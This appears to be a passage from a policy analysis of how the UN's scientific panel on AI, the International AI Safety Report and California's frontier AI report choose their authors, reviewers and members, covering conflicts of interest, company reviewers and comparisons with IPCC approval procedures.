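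Much of this is an objection to the UN dealing with AI at all, whoever sits on the Panel. The Panel has no power to regulate anything. As for authoritarian regimes, China's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel did not stop the US from taking part in it under two presidents. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The public knows how many people applied, which organisations reviewed them and who was chosen, but Guterres's statement gives no reasons for the choices. The US did not lack members. Desmarais notes in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the list includes Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Both serve as individuals, so the US government cannot withdraw them as it withdrew its nominee from the Expert Advisory Panel.

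Ukraine supported the Panel but expressed "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The delegates voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov alone. Mexico was happy with the selection but also regretted that the vote was on the whole list.

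Members serving in a "personal capacity" take no instructions, but as Ukraine's complaint shows, a government may have proposed them and may employ them, directly or through a company it owns. While governments were still negotiating, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a stricter rule that would have excluded anyone then working for a government or a company, or receiving substantial consulting fees from one. Former employees could still have applied. The rule would have kept Neznamov out if Ukraine's description is accurate, but also every member who currently works in government or industry. The UN chose a wider range of experience and relies on members to disclose their interests.

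Governments can still lobby the Panel in public. After the vote, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". Iran's representative wanted it to listen to developing countries. The UK's representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. The members don't have to follow any of this advice.

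### Who wanted governments closer

Diplomats disagreed for months about how much influence governments should have over the Panel. Under a first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, the General Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40 people, and the Secretary-General would have appointed a separate committee of 20 experts to oversee the reports. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) has a single panel of 40 people, who serve in their personal capacity. A July draft (United Nations, 2025) adds the words "with balanced geographic representation". Dropping the elected committee removed the part of the plan that would have given the Assembly the most control over people close to the drafting.

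The developing countries lost the argument over a channel for administrative guidance. Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that they also wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominating experts. Everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies.

Richer countries had a principled reason for keeping governments at a distance, since a scientific body that takes guidance from 193 governments will struggle to look scientific. But many of them were also sending officials to comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The balance of membership may explain some of the difference. The developing countries' bloc, known as the Group of 77 and China, has 134 of the UN's 193 members (69%), but only 12 of the 30 countries with a seat on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel (40%). A government is likely to be more relaxed about official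 comments when its allies write most of them. It also helps that the Report's chair can ignore those comments, whereas the developing countries were asking for a formal role in the UN Panel's governance.

Developing countries wanted a say over the Panel partly so that its reports would be relevant to them. Few of the leading AI companies are based in these countries, whose priorities are often access to AI and the skills to use it. At the February vote, Uruguay's representative spoke for the bloc and stressed fair inclusion in AI governance. She said she regretted that there had been a vote at all.

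### What line-by-line approval does

The IPCC gives governments a power over wording that both AI bodies withhold. According to Oweke, governments also help to define the questions and review the drafts, while experts are responsible for assessing the evidence and writing the reports. Delegates approve the wording line by line, with lead authors in the room. They work by consensus, so a single determined delegation can hold up a sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. A government can therefore remove a true statement much more easily than it can insert a false one.

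The best-known example is from Berlin in April 2014, when delegates were approving the summary of the IPCC's report on mitigating climate change. The authors' draft had charts that showed greenhouse gas emissions by country income group. Some developing countries objected. Governments were due to agree a climate treaty in Paris the following year, and a country's grouping could be used in arguments about how much it should cut its emissions. The delegates removed the charts.

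They also cut most of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on that subject, complained in an open letter to the working group's leaders that about three-quarters of the text had been cut. He blamed the procedure more than the delegates. Many delegates also represented their governments in the climate negotiations, so they were editing an assessment of their own work. When one delegation objected to a passage, the quickest way to reach consensus was usually to delete it.

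The deleted charts remained in the full report and its technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line. But ministers and journalists mostly read the summary for policymakers, from which governments had removed the charts.

Defenders of the procedure argue that it commits governments to the result. A delegation that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dispute the science when negotiations start, and as a result 195 governments accept the same account of the climate. Some scientists who wrote the report also found the objections in Berlin reasonable. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues argued in *Science* that the way a chart groups countries has political implications, so scientists should not treat the choice as neutral. Stavins's complaint is harder to answer with this argument, because the section on cooperation lost much more than one contestable way of sorting data.

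Approving a report makes it awkward for a government to deny the evidence but does not commit it to act, and a later administration may not feel bound by what an earlier one accepted. American delegates took part in approving IPCC summaries for decades, yet the US has left the Paris Agreement.

The same power would probably have weakened the International AI Safety Report. In an IPCC-style session, Seoighe could have delayed approval of each sentence he thought too gloomy, and with a summit days away the others might have given in. The US could have done the same in 2026 instead of leaving. Passages that affect national industries, such as those on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would have been the most likely to be cut or weakened. The session would have proved that governments accept the Report's findings, which the Report now lacks proof of, but those findings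 would have been less substantial.

Morse and colleagues' Oxford proposal for the UN was a compromise in which an amendment would have needed the votes of two-thirds of a council of 40 governments, or 27. In Berlin, a small group of objectors could get charts deleted because the others wanted consensus. Under the two-thirds rule, the same group would have needed to persuade most of the other governments. Morse and colleagues argue that this rule suits a panel that has to publish every year and covers issues well beyond science.

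Unlike IPCC authors, the experts could not have refused an amendment. If the council's seats had matched the make-up of the General Assembly, the Group of 77 and China would have held about 28 of the 40, one more than it needed to pass an amendment. The proposal reserved only some of the seats for regions and asked for the leading AI countries to be included, so the bloc might have held fewer, and its members do not always vote together. Even so, the possibility of such a majority probably helps explain why richer countries preferred a Panel whose text no government could change.

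## The writing group: how authors are picked and where they work

Government nominees can only comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, so its contents depend mostly on the people who write it. Bengio appoints them with the secretariat's advice, and the UK government's rules don't require him to advertise the work or give reasons for his choices. For IPCC reports, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses among them.

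### How the writers got the job

Bengio's institute, Mila, advertised for people to help write the first report. Its *Call for applications* was open to people who had almost finished a PhD or had equivalent experience, and who knew one of four subjects well: misuse of AI, its effects on society, the testing of capabilities, or risk management. Employees of commercial companies could not apply. Each writer would draft one or more sections of up to ten pages, in one or two weeks of full-time work in March 2024, and would be paid and credited as a co-author.

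The writers then had to revise their sections after comments from the government nominees and others, and check them again after "central writers" had edited them. This small core team went over everything, which helps a text by so many people read as one report. It also means that fewer people controlled the wording than are on the long list of contributors.

Mila asked for only modest experience, though the report was for a summit of world leaders. At least one writer of the 2026 edition was still a student. Tiancheng Hu co-wrote the section on current capabilities while doing a PhD at the University of Cambridge, according to the university. Doctoral students can suit the work because much of the evidence comes from experiments on models that are a year or two old, and they often know these better than their supervisors do. Professors are also less likely to be free for two weeks. But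 it is hard for a student to argue with a Turing Award winner who decides whom to invite next time.

The 2026 edition has 33 writers: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Thirteen also wrote for the 2025 edition, and four of those (Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Kwan Yee Ng) have written for all three editions. The other 20 were new, including both lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Bengio and colleagues describe how they reviewed the drafts but not how Bengio found the new writers. The previous lead writer, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, advised Bengio while the team planned the new edition, and Privitera's colleague Philip Fox became a core writer.

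### Who drafted the UN and California reports

The UN Panel's 40 members also write its reports. They produced the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) through a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, and they take joint responsibility for the whole text.

The Panel's members also had help. The report's last page lists three people from the UN University, the UN's research arm, under "Editing and Drafting Support". To protect the Panel's independence, these three answer to the Panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters. The same page lists nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN: three from UNESCO, two each from the International Telecommunication Union and the UN human rights office, and one each from the industrial development agency and the peacekeeping department. A rapporteur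 may take notes or write a first draft, depending on the UN body, and the page has no explanation of what these nine did or whom they answered to. Several of their employers run AI programmes. The rapporteurs' role may well have been minor, but outsiders can't tell who first wrote any given paragraph.

In California, Newsom chose the three co-leads, who drew the other authors from their own institutions. In December 2024, the co-leads promised a first draft with input from scholars there (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors including the co-leads, of whom 14 work at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at the Carnegie Endowment. Bommasani (Stanford) and Scott Singer (Carnegie) were the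 lead writers, with five senior advisers and a writing and editing group of 13. The co-leads looked more widely for reviewers of the March 2025 draft. They name 24, many of them law professors, and they also invited public comments.

Newsom's choice of co-leads was not neutral. He had just vetoed SB 1047, saying it would hold back innovation, CalMatters reported, and co-lead Fei-Fei Li had argued against the bill in *Fortune* a month before the legislature passed it. But the group did not produce a report against regulation. It recommended outside testing of models and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 1047 had contained versions of both.

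### Where the 2026 writers work

Bengio and colleagues list an employer, or the word "independent", beside each of the 33 writers' names. The table sorts the writers by that entry, so it leaves out second and earlier jobs.

| Employer | Writers | Organisations | Doubtful cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 14 | Oxford (2), Stanford (2), Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Iowa State, Maastricht, MIT, Princeton, Stony Brook, Toronto | None |
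| Academic research institutes | 4 | Alan Turing Institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Inria, Mila | Inria is a French state body and could count as a public agency. Mila is the chair's own institute. |
| Policy institutes | 7 | Forethought (2), Carnegie Endowment, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Demos, KIRA Center | All but Carnegie and Demos work mainly on advanced AI or extreme risks. |
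| AI safety and evaluation organisations | 5 | Apollo Research, Concordia AI, Epoch AI, SaferAI, Telic Research | Epoch AI mostly measures trends in AI. Telic Research is here because of its writer's published work on AI risk. |
| Public agencies | 1 | Advanced Research + Invention Agency (UK) | None |
| Independent | 2 | None | The list does not show who pays them. |

Eighteen of the 33 writers work at universities or academic research institutes. Five work for organisations whose main work is studying AI safety or evaluating AI systems. Another five work at policy institutes that focus on advanced AI or extreme risks, so a broader definition of the safety group would include ten writers, or 30%.

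The nine organisations that employ these ten writers would have less reason to exist if the risks of AI were small, and a reader who thinks the risks are overblown might object to that. But a report on AI safety that left out everyone who studies it full-time would be much worse. A writer's employer is also an unreliable guide to their opinions. Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI works on jobs and wages, for example, while some of the university researchers have spent their careers on AI safety.

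The list is more clearly imbalanced by geography. Concordia AI, in Beijing, is the only employer in the table known to be outside Europe and North America. The UN Panel, by contrast, has members who work in Burkina Faso, Uganda, Brazil and India. The list doesn't give nationalities, so some of Bengio's writers may well come from developing countries, but hardly any work in one.

### The senior advisers

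The 24 senior advisers are more established than the writers, and 17 of them are at universities. All but one, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, had also advised on the 2025 edition, which had 32 advisers. Turnover was much higher among the writers, most of whom Bengio replaced between editions.

Advisers seem to leave the role when they join a company or a government safety body. In 2024 Bengio noted that Pascale Fung contributed before taking a job at Meta, and Paul Christiano before joining the US AI Safety Institute. The UK government's 2025 edition of the report has a similar note about Olubayo Adekanmbi and the company EqualyzAI.

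Several advisers are famous for opinions that other advisers reject. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, including the danger that it takes control from people. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has argued for years that machines pursuing badly chosen goals could resist correction. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks much of this worry is misplaced. He wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor, who is in the writing group. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the pair's claim that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks), because there are no past cases from which to calibrate an estimate.

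The writers also disagree among themselves. Casper's paper is partly an attack on a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that Bommasani wrote with 16 others. Bommasani's group argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching policies. Casper and colleagues reply that companies hold much of the evidence and publish only some of it, so a government that waits for proof may never get it. They want rules that first make companies disclose information, and they compare the call for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. Bommasani and Casper have both written for all three editions of Bengio's report, each of which discusses how governments should act under uncertainty.

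With these people involved, both camps saw the draft, so a crude error about either side's position is unlikely to have got through. Critics also have some leverage, because an adviser who was very unhappy could ask Bengio to remove their name, and people would notice if someone as well known as Narayanan were missing.

But the advisers' influence is informal. They have no right to a dissent note, and no record of their comments is public. Narayanan's name on the list doesn't show whether he persuaded the writers to change a chapter. Because of the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, nobody can quote the text as proof that Hinton and Narayanan agree.

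The writing group's range of views is also limited. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is the best-known scientist to dismiss the idea that AI systems will escape human control. He worked at Meta until late 2025, so Mila's ban on company employees would have kept him out of the first writing group. Such a ban leaves out some of the most confident critics of AI safety research, because they work for companies. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is doing now, are not on the list either, though neither works for an AI company.

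### Ties to companies and funders

None of the 33 writers lists an AI company as an employer. The UN describes its Panel's members as independent of any company, but it did not ban company employees, and a few members work for Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers. A ban on employees still leaves other ties, because a professor can take research grants from an AI company, advise it, own part of it or hope to work there.

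In 2020, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's role in AI research with the tobacco industry's role in health research. According to Casper and colleagues' summary, a large majority of the computer science academics they sampled had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or awards from one. The sample came from Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Each of these universities employs at least one writer of the 2026 edition. The result is now old, as it predates the chatbot boom.

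A larger and more recent count covers natural language processing, the research field behind chatbots. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) classified the affiliations printed on 58,687 papers. Over the whole period, 27.65% of the papers had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and was more than a third in 2024. Company staff without academic co-authors wrote only 2.7% of the papers, so most papers with a company author also had an academic one.

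Bosten and Kleinberg count every such paper as a conflict of interest, under a strict definition that lets a person have a conflict without acting on it. Their method misses a professor who lists only a university but gets part of their income from company grants. It also counts a paper by nine academics and one Google engineer the same as one by nine engineers and one academic. The figure therefore shows fairly well how much academia and industry have mixed in the field, but it is a poor measure of how many academics have interests at stake.

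*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) covers a neighbouring field, but it looked for ties that authors hadn't disclosed on their papers. It reports that funding and collaboration were more common than present or past employment, and that steady support went to a small number of academics. If AI research is similar, the table of employers above misses the most common ties, and how much it misses varies greatly from author to author. Journal declarations don't reliably fill the gap. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), scientists know to declare payments and shares, but vary in whether they declare past funding, joint projects or special access to a company's data.

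Some ties among the authors and advisers are on record. Casper and colleagues checked the 17 authors of Bommasani's 2024 article and found that five had links to for-profit companies that the article had left out. Three of the five have also worked on commissioned assessments:

- Li, the California co-lead, co-founded World Labs.
- Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the California group and to Bengio's report until 2025, co-founded Together.ai.
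- Gaël Varoquaux, a senior adviser on all three editions of Bengio's report, co-founded :probabl.

Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale, reviewed the California draft. In October 2024 the article's authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any.

Casper was arguing against these people, so he had a motive to make the ties look bad, but he is right that they exist and that a state official would want to know about them. It is less clear how much they matter for California. SB 53, the law that followed the report, targets the largest developers of frontier models, and neither World Labs nor Together.ai was one. A founder could still gain or lose from the general climate for AI regulation. The California report lists Li and Liang under Stanford alone, and its authors write that they give organisations only to identify people.

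A tie can also begin after the work is finished. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the California co-leads, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. SB 53 covers Anthropic. The California group had finished seven months earlier, and nothing suggests that Cuéllar was expecting the offer at the time. But the report lists him as president of the Carnegie Endowment, so an official who reads it today won't learn of his tie to Anthropic.

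Writers can also have financial ties through their employers. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as Epoch has acknowledged. Two Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, wrote for the 2025 edition. Bengio added a note to the front of that edition about OpenAI's new model, o3, and included a chart with its FrontierMath score. The score may be sound, and Besiroglu and Ho may have had nothing to do with the note, but Bengio did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the test.

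Many of the smaller institutes depend on philanthropy rather than companies. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has made grants to Epoch AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, each of which employs a writer of the 2026 edition. The Report doesn't list the funders of its contributors' institutes, so readers can't tell from it how much of each institute's budget comes from one source, or how many other institutes share that source.

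Open Philanthropy doesn't sell AI models, though its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Its influence is mostly on which research questions get funded. It has treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority for about a decade, so more people have jobs and publications in that subject than otherwise would. The foundation didn't need to change anyone's mind, because it could fund people who already agreed with it. When Bengio looks for experts on loss of control, many of the qualified candidates will have come through institutions it has funded. By the same reasoning, subjects without a wealthy funder have fewer experts to invite.

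The UN Panel is more open about the funding of its own work. On the last page of the preliminary report, the United Nations thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, and says the Panel could not have done its job without them. The report doesn't list the amounts.

### People who work on more than one assessment

Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN Panel had an earlier role in the International AI Safety Report. Several of California's authors and reviewers have also had a role in it. The table combines the contributor lists of all three bodies.

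| Person | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | California report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair | Reviewed the draft |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer, 2024 and 2025 | Member | None |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser, 2024 to 2026 | Member | None |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee | Member | None |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | Member | None |
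| Rishi Bommasani | Writer, 2024 to 2026 | None | Lead writer |
| Scott Singer | Writer, 2026 | None | Lead writer |
| Deborah Raji | Writer, 2024 and 2025 | None | Writing and editing group |
| Percy Liang | Senior adviser, 2024 and 2025 | None | Senior adviser |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser, 2024 and 2025 | None | Senior adviser |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Informal reviewer, 2026 | None | Co-lead |
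| Elena Cryst | Informal reviewer, 2026 | None | Writing and editing group |
| Arvind Narayanan | Senior adviser, 2024 to 2026 | None | Reviewed the draft |
| Jessica Newman | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | None | Reviewed the draft |

The UN's overlap is small, at five of 40 people. California's is larger, at seven of 23 authors, including both lead writers. Bengio commented on Cuéllar's draft in 2025, and Cuéllar commented on Bengio's next one. The California authors also took their definition of artificial general intelligence from Bengio's 2025 edition. Some of the same people worked on both reports, which is relevant to a legislator who finds the same point in each.

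The usual defence is that the field is small. An assessment needs people who understand the newest models, can write for politicians, have no job at an AI company, and can put other work aside to meet a summit deadline. More than a third of recent language-processing papers have a company author, so the last two conditions alone rule out many candidates. Those who remain tend to know one another, and a chair short of time will call the ones who delivered last time. Experience is also useful, because Ludermir and Heidari could tell the UN's newcomers how an earlier assessment had gone wrong.

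This defence is partly right. The UN had a large pool of applicants and filled 35 of its 40 places with people who don't appear in the table, which suggests that general expertise in AI is not scarce. But it hasn't published how many applicants met its standard, and its remit is much wider than Bengio's, with room for specialists in children's rights and crop science. Bengio found 20 new writers for the 2026 edition, so he could presumably have found more than one new adviser.

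California's pool of candidates was small mainly because the co-leads took all their authors from Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie. Stanford had Bommasani and Liang, who helped coin the term "foundation model" for the systems the report covers. Almost anyone choosing authors would have shortlisted those two. It is harder to argue that the other 18 authors the co-leads recruited had to come from these three institutions.

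## Company and civil-society participants: reviewers and panel members

None of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists an AI company as an employer, but 18 companies commented on the draft. The UN Panel's preliminary report had several authors who work for companies but no announced company reviewers.

### When outside reviewers see the draft

Companies and civil-society groups join in the second round of review, when the writers already have a consolidated draft. They can dispute a claim or point to a missing study, but have little chance of changing what the chapters cover. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that he narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation". He doesn't say whom he consulted, so some companies may have had an earlier chance to comment.

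Bengio and colleagues promise to use comments "where appropriate", but they don't explain what they ask reviewers to check, how long reviewers have, or what would make a change inappropriate. The published procedure doesn't entitle a company to a reply if the writers reject its comment.

The UK government's rules of February 2024 don't mention companies or civil-society groups. Their role goes back to May 2024, when the UK government announced that the full report would "take on evidence from industry, civil society" and others. Companies can affect what the writers know by sending evidence, but reading a draft also lets them see what the writers have concluded and argue about the wording. By the 2025 edition, companies were both sending evidence and commenting on a draft, in a review that the UK government says the secretariat organised.

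### Who reviewed the 2026 edition

The 18 company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build the kind of system the Report is about. Cohere, IBM, LG AI Research and Naver also develop large models. Hugging Face hosts other people's models, Deloitte is a consultancy, and Advai tests AI systems. Digital Umuganda and Qhala are small firms from Rwanda and Kenya.

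No Chinese company is on the list. The United Nations preliminary report attributes almost all leading general-purpose models to companies in the US and China, and describes Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, as highly competitive. The International AI Safety Report has a section on open-weight models, and its writers heard from Meta and Hugging Face on the subject but not, at least formally, from the Chinese developers. Two Tsinghua University professors were among the senior advisers, and China has a nominee, but neither role replaces having a company check claims about its own products. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing. Bengio and colleagues don't say whether the absent companies declined or were not invited.

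The 30 civil-society reviewers are an even more mixed group. They include research institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND, Britain's Royal Society, the Mozilla Foundation and the Israel Democracy Institute. They also include NASSCOM, a trade association that represents India's technology companies and would fit better on the industry list, and AI Forum New Zealand, which has companies among its members. "Civil society" here seems to mean any organisation that isn't itself a company, so a reader who takes the 30 as a counterweight to the 18 industry reviewers will overestimate how many are independent of business.

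Few of the 30 represent people whom AI might harm. None is a trade union, for example, although the Report has a section on labour markets. Most are research or policy bodies, so their comments are probably more useful on evidence than on what the writers have overlooked in ordinary workplaces.

Nobody has published how the secretariat chose the reviewers. Countries with a seat on the nominee panel are well represented among them, including small ones. The Australian government names four Australian organisations that contributed to the 2026 edition: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. These are four of the 48 reviewing organisations. According to the government's page on the 2025 edition, three of the four also contributed to that edition, as did a temporary AI expert group that the government had set up. This pattern would make sense if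 governments suggested reviewers, which would extend their influence a little beyond their own nominees. It would also make sense if the secretariat asked for a good geographical spread.

Five of the 30 civil-society organisations employ someone who helped to write the Report or advised the chair. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter. The writing group included Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Jane Munga, also of Carnegie, was a senior adviser. The Carnegie Endowment published a web page on the Report under Singer's and Munga's names. None of the 18 companies employed any of the Report's writers or senior advisers, according to the affiliations it lists.

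The comments from these five organisations were not really outside reviews. Academic journals usually avoid reviewers from an author's own institution, because colleagues may go easy on each other and often share the same assumptions. Even so, the people who commented were probably not the ones who wrote, dozens of researchers at one institute don't all hold the same opinion, and the comments may well have been good. Without the five, the number of civil-society reviewers falls to 25, or 24 if NASSCOM is also excluded.

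A third list names 71 "informal reviewers" without their employers. It includes James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, so at least two people from Google commented in addition to its formal company review. It also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI. Each organization has a researcher in the writing group. The informal reviewers may be the subject specialists who read the early drafts, although Bengio and colleagues don't say so. If they are, some company staff saw chapters well before the companies' formal review.

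### What companies can add and how they can weaken a text

Companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, so they can correct writers who have confused two versions of a model or misread a test result. According to the 2026 edition, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company can quickly confirm whether such statements are true of its own products.

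Unpublished facts are harder to use. The writers are supposed to be open about their sources, so they can't base a finding on something a company told them in confidence. They can soften a sentence that the company says will soon be out of date, or ask the company to publish. Companies may not want to publish early or even warn the writers. OpenAI's o3 results came after the 2025 edition was written, and no rule requires a company that reviews a draft to mention what it will release next month.

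Companies can also damage an assessment without saying anything false, most obviously by pressing for changes in wording. A single request to change "will" to "could" is often reasonable, because the writers may have been overconfident. But if eighteen companies each ask for a few such changes and none asks for the opposite, the text becomes more tentative about risks. Companies' differing interests limit this drift. For instance, Hugging Face has reason to defend open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Companies are more likely to agree on whether voluntary commitments are enough.

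Large companies can also spend more time reviewing. Microsoft can give each chapter to a specialist and have a policy team combine the results, while a small institute might have one person reading the whole draft in the evenings. Even writers who try to judge comments on merit alone can only consider the ones they receive. Civil-society reviewers outnumber companies, but that doesn't help much if most have only a few hours to spare.

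Companies can also be selective about what they release. The UK's rules accept that not all sources will be peer-reviewed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the Report's writers use their own judgment to pick high-quality sources, looking at originality, impact and openness about methods. A company's own technical report can meet these criteria, so a company can publish a favourable result, point the writers to it during the review, and withhold an unfavourable one.

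Very little of this is documented for AI assessments. Companies are known to have reviewed the 2025 and 2026 editions. The UK found their input valuable, and the writers accepted some of the feedback. The writers also rely partly on what companies publish about themselves. No specific correction by a company is public, and neither is any attempt to weaken a passage. The points about pressure, staff time and selective release are inferred from companies' interests and capabilities. The benefits are mostly inferred too, apart from the UK's general thanks.

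### Whether anyone can check the comments

No AI assessment appears to have published the review comments it received together with the writers' replies, so outsiders can't tell which inferences are right. The two dissent notes in the interim report come closest. The UN Panel describes its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which was still to come in July 2026. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. Readers can compare California's public draft with the final report, but they can't tell who asked for each change.

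The IPCC is much more open. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to review a draft. Reviewers must keep it confidential, and the authors write a reply to every comment on the first and second drafts. Review Editors, who are separate from the authors, ensure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment. When the final report comes out, the IPCC publishes both drafts, the comments and the replies.

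The IPCC (2024) counts 78,007 comments on the first of the three main volumes of its latest assessment, the one on the physical science of climate change. Of these, 23,462 were on the first draft, 51,387 on the second, and 3,158 from the final round, in which governments comment on the summary. The whole assessment received 206,478 comments.

Many of the exchanges are dull, but readers can see who asked, what they asked and what the authors did about it. In the IPCC's file for the second draft, a reviewer named Torbjorn Tornqvist asks whether a section he had commented on has moved to another volume. The authors reply that it was out of scope for their chapter and that they had shared relevant material with the other group. The IPCC's *Final Government Distribution Comments* also names each government beside its remarks, such as Iran's request for more on the sources of climate change. The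 IPCC promises written replies only for comments on the first two drafts, so it is harder to follow what happened to these last ones.

Bengio's team could copy this on a much smaller scale. If each of the 48 organisations sent 100 comments, there would be 4,800 to publish, about 6% of the IPCC's figure for one volume. The more serious objection is that companies might stop sharing anything sensitive, and some comments on biological or cyber risks shouldn't be public in any case. The secretariat could remove those passages and publish the rest after the Report, as the IPCC does. A company would then have to decide whether it would let journalists read its request to soften a sentence. Companies that had asked only for corrections would benefit, because they could show this.

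The 2024 rules require the process to be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality. The UK has met this requirement by publishing the procedure and the reviewers' names. From the names, a reader can tell that OpenAI saw the draft but not how many comments it sent.

### Company employees on the UN Panel

A reviewer comments on a finished draft and has no further say, while a member of the UN Panel helps choose the topics and write the text. A company employee who sits on the Panel therefore has far more influence than a company that reviews a draft.

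In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke writes that four of the 40 members have primary positions at big US technology firms. His count matches the United Nations list of members if Salesforce, which sells business software, is included as big tech. Three more members hold senior posts at companies based outside the US.

| Member | Nationality | Company post | Other posts in the UN list |
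| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | None |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | None |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta | None |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist of Salesforce | Professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops AI | AI Research Institute; chair of Russia's AI ethics commission |
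| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing | Physics professor |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | Chief executive of CoastGIS | None |

That makes seven of 40 members, or 17.5%, though Savarese, Neznamov and Orús each have a second post, and it is debatable which is the main one. Four other members have weaker ties to companies. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of the AI services firm Ghamut, Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a research laboratory. Including them brings the total to 11, more than a quarter of the Panel. Fewer members have their main post in civil society. The clearest example is Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the health non-profit PATH.

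The UN allows no more than two panel members of any nationality. The two Americans are university professors, and none of the four members at US companies is American. The limit prevents any country from dominating the panel through its citizens, but it doesn't cover where members' employers are based. The four company employees and two professors work for American institutions, as do several other members who teach at American universities.

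Guterres called the Panel "fully independent" when he presented the names at a press conference, CTV News reported. Members serve as individuals, and as UN experts on mission they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, which would include an employer. A reviewer from Meta, by contrast, openly speaks for Meta. The promise limits what a company can ask of an employee on the Panel, but the employee still has a career there and may hold shares.

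The usual argument for having them on the Panel is their knowledge. The Panel reports that only a handful of organisations can train the most powerful models and that most countries lack the expertise to assess them. Someone who has worked inside one of those organisations can tell colleagues which published claims to take seriously. But going by the UN's short biographies, only some of the seven work on such models. Nickel researches the alignment and governance of frontier AI, and Savarese specialises in AI agents and generative AI. Barral is an expert in imaging and robotics, Tadesse works on AI for social and environmental problems, and Dramé runs a small company that advises governments. Nobody on the Panel is from OpenAI or Anthropic. Contracts would also prevent company researchers from sharing most of what outsiders don't already know.

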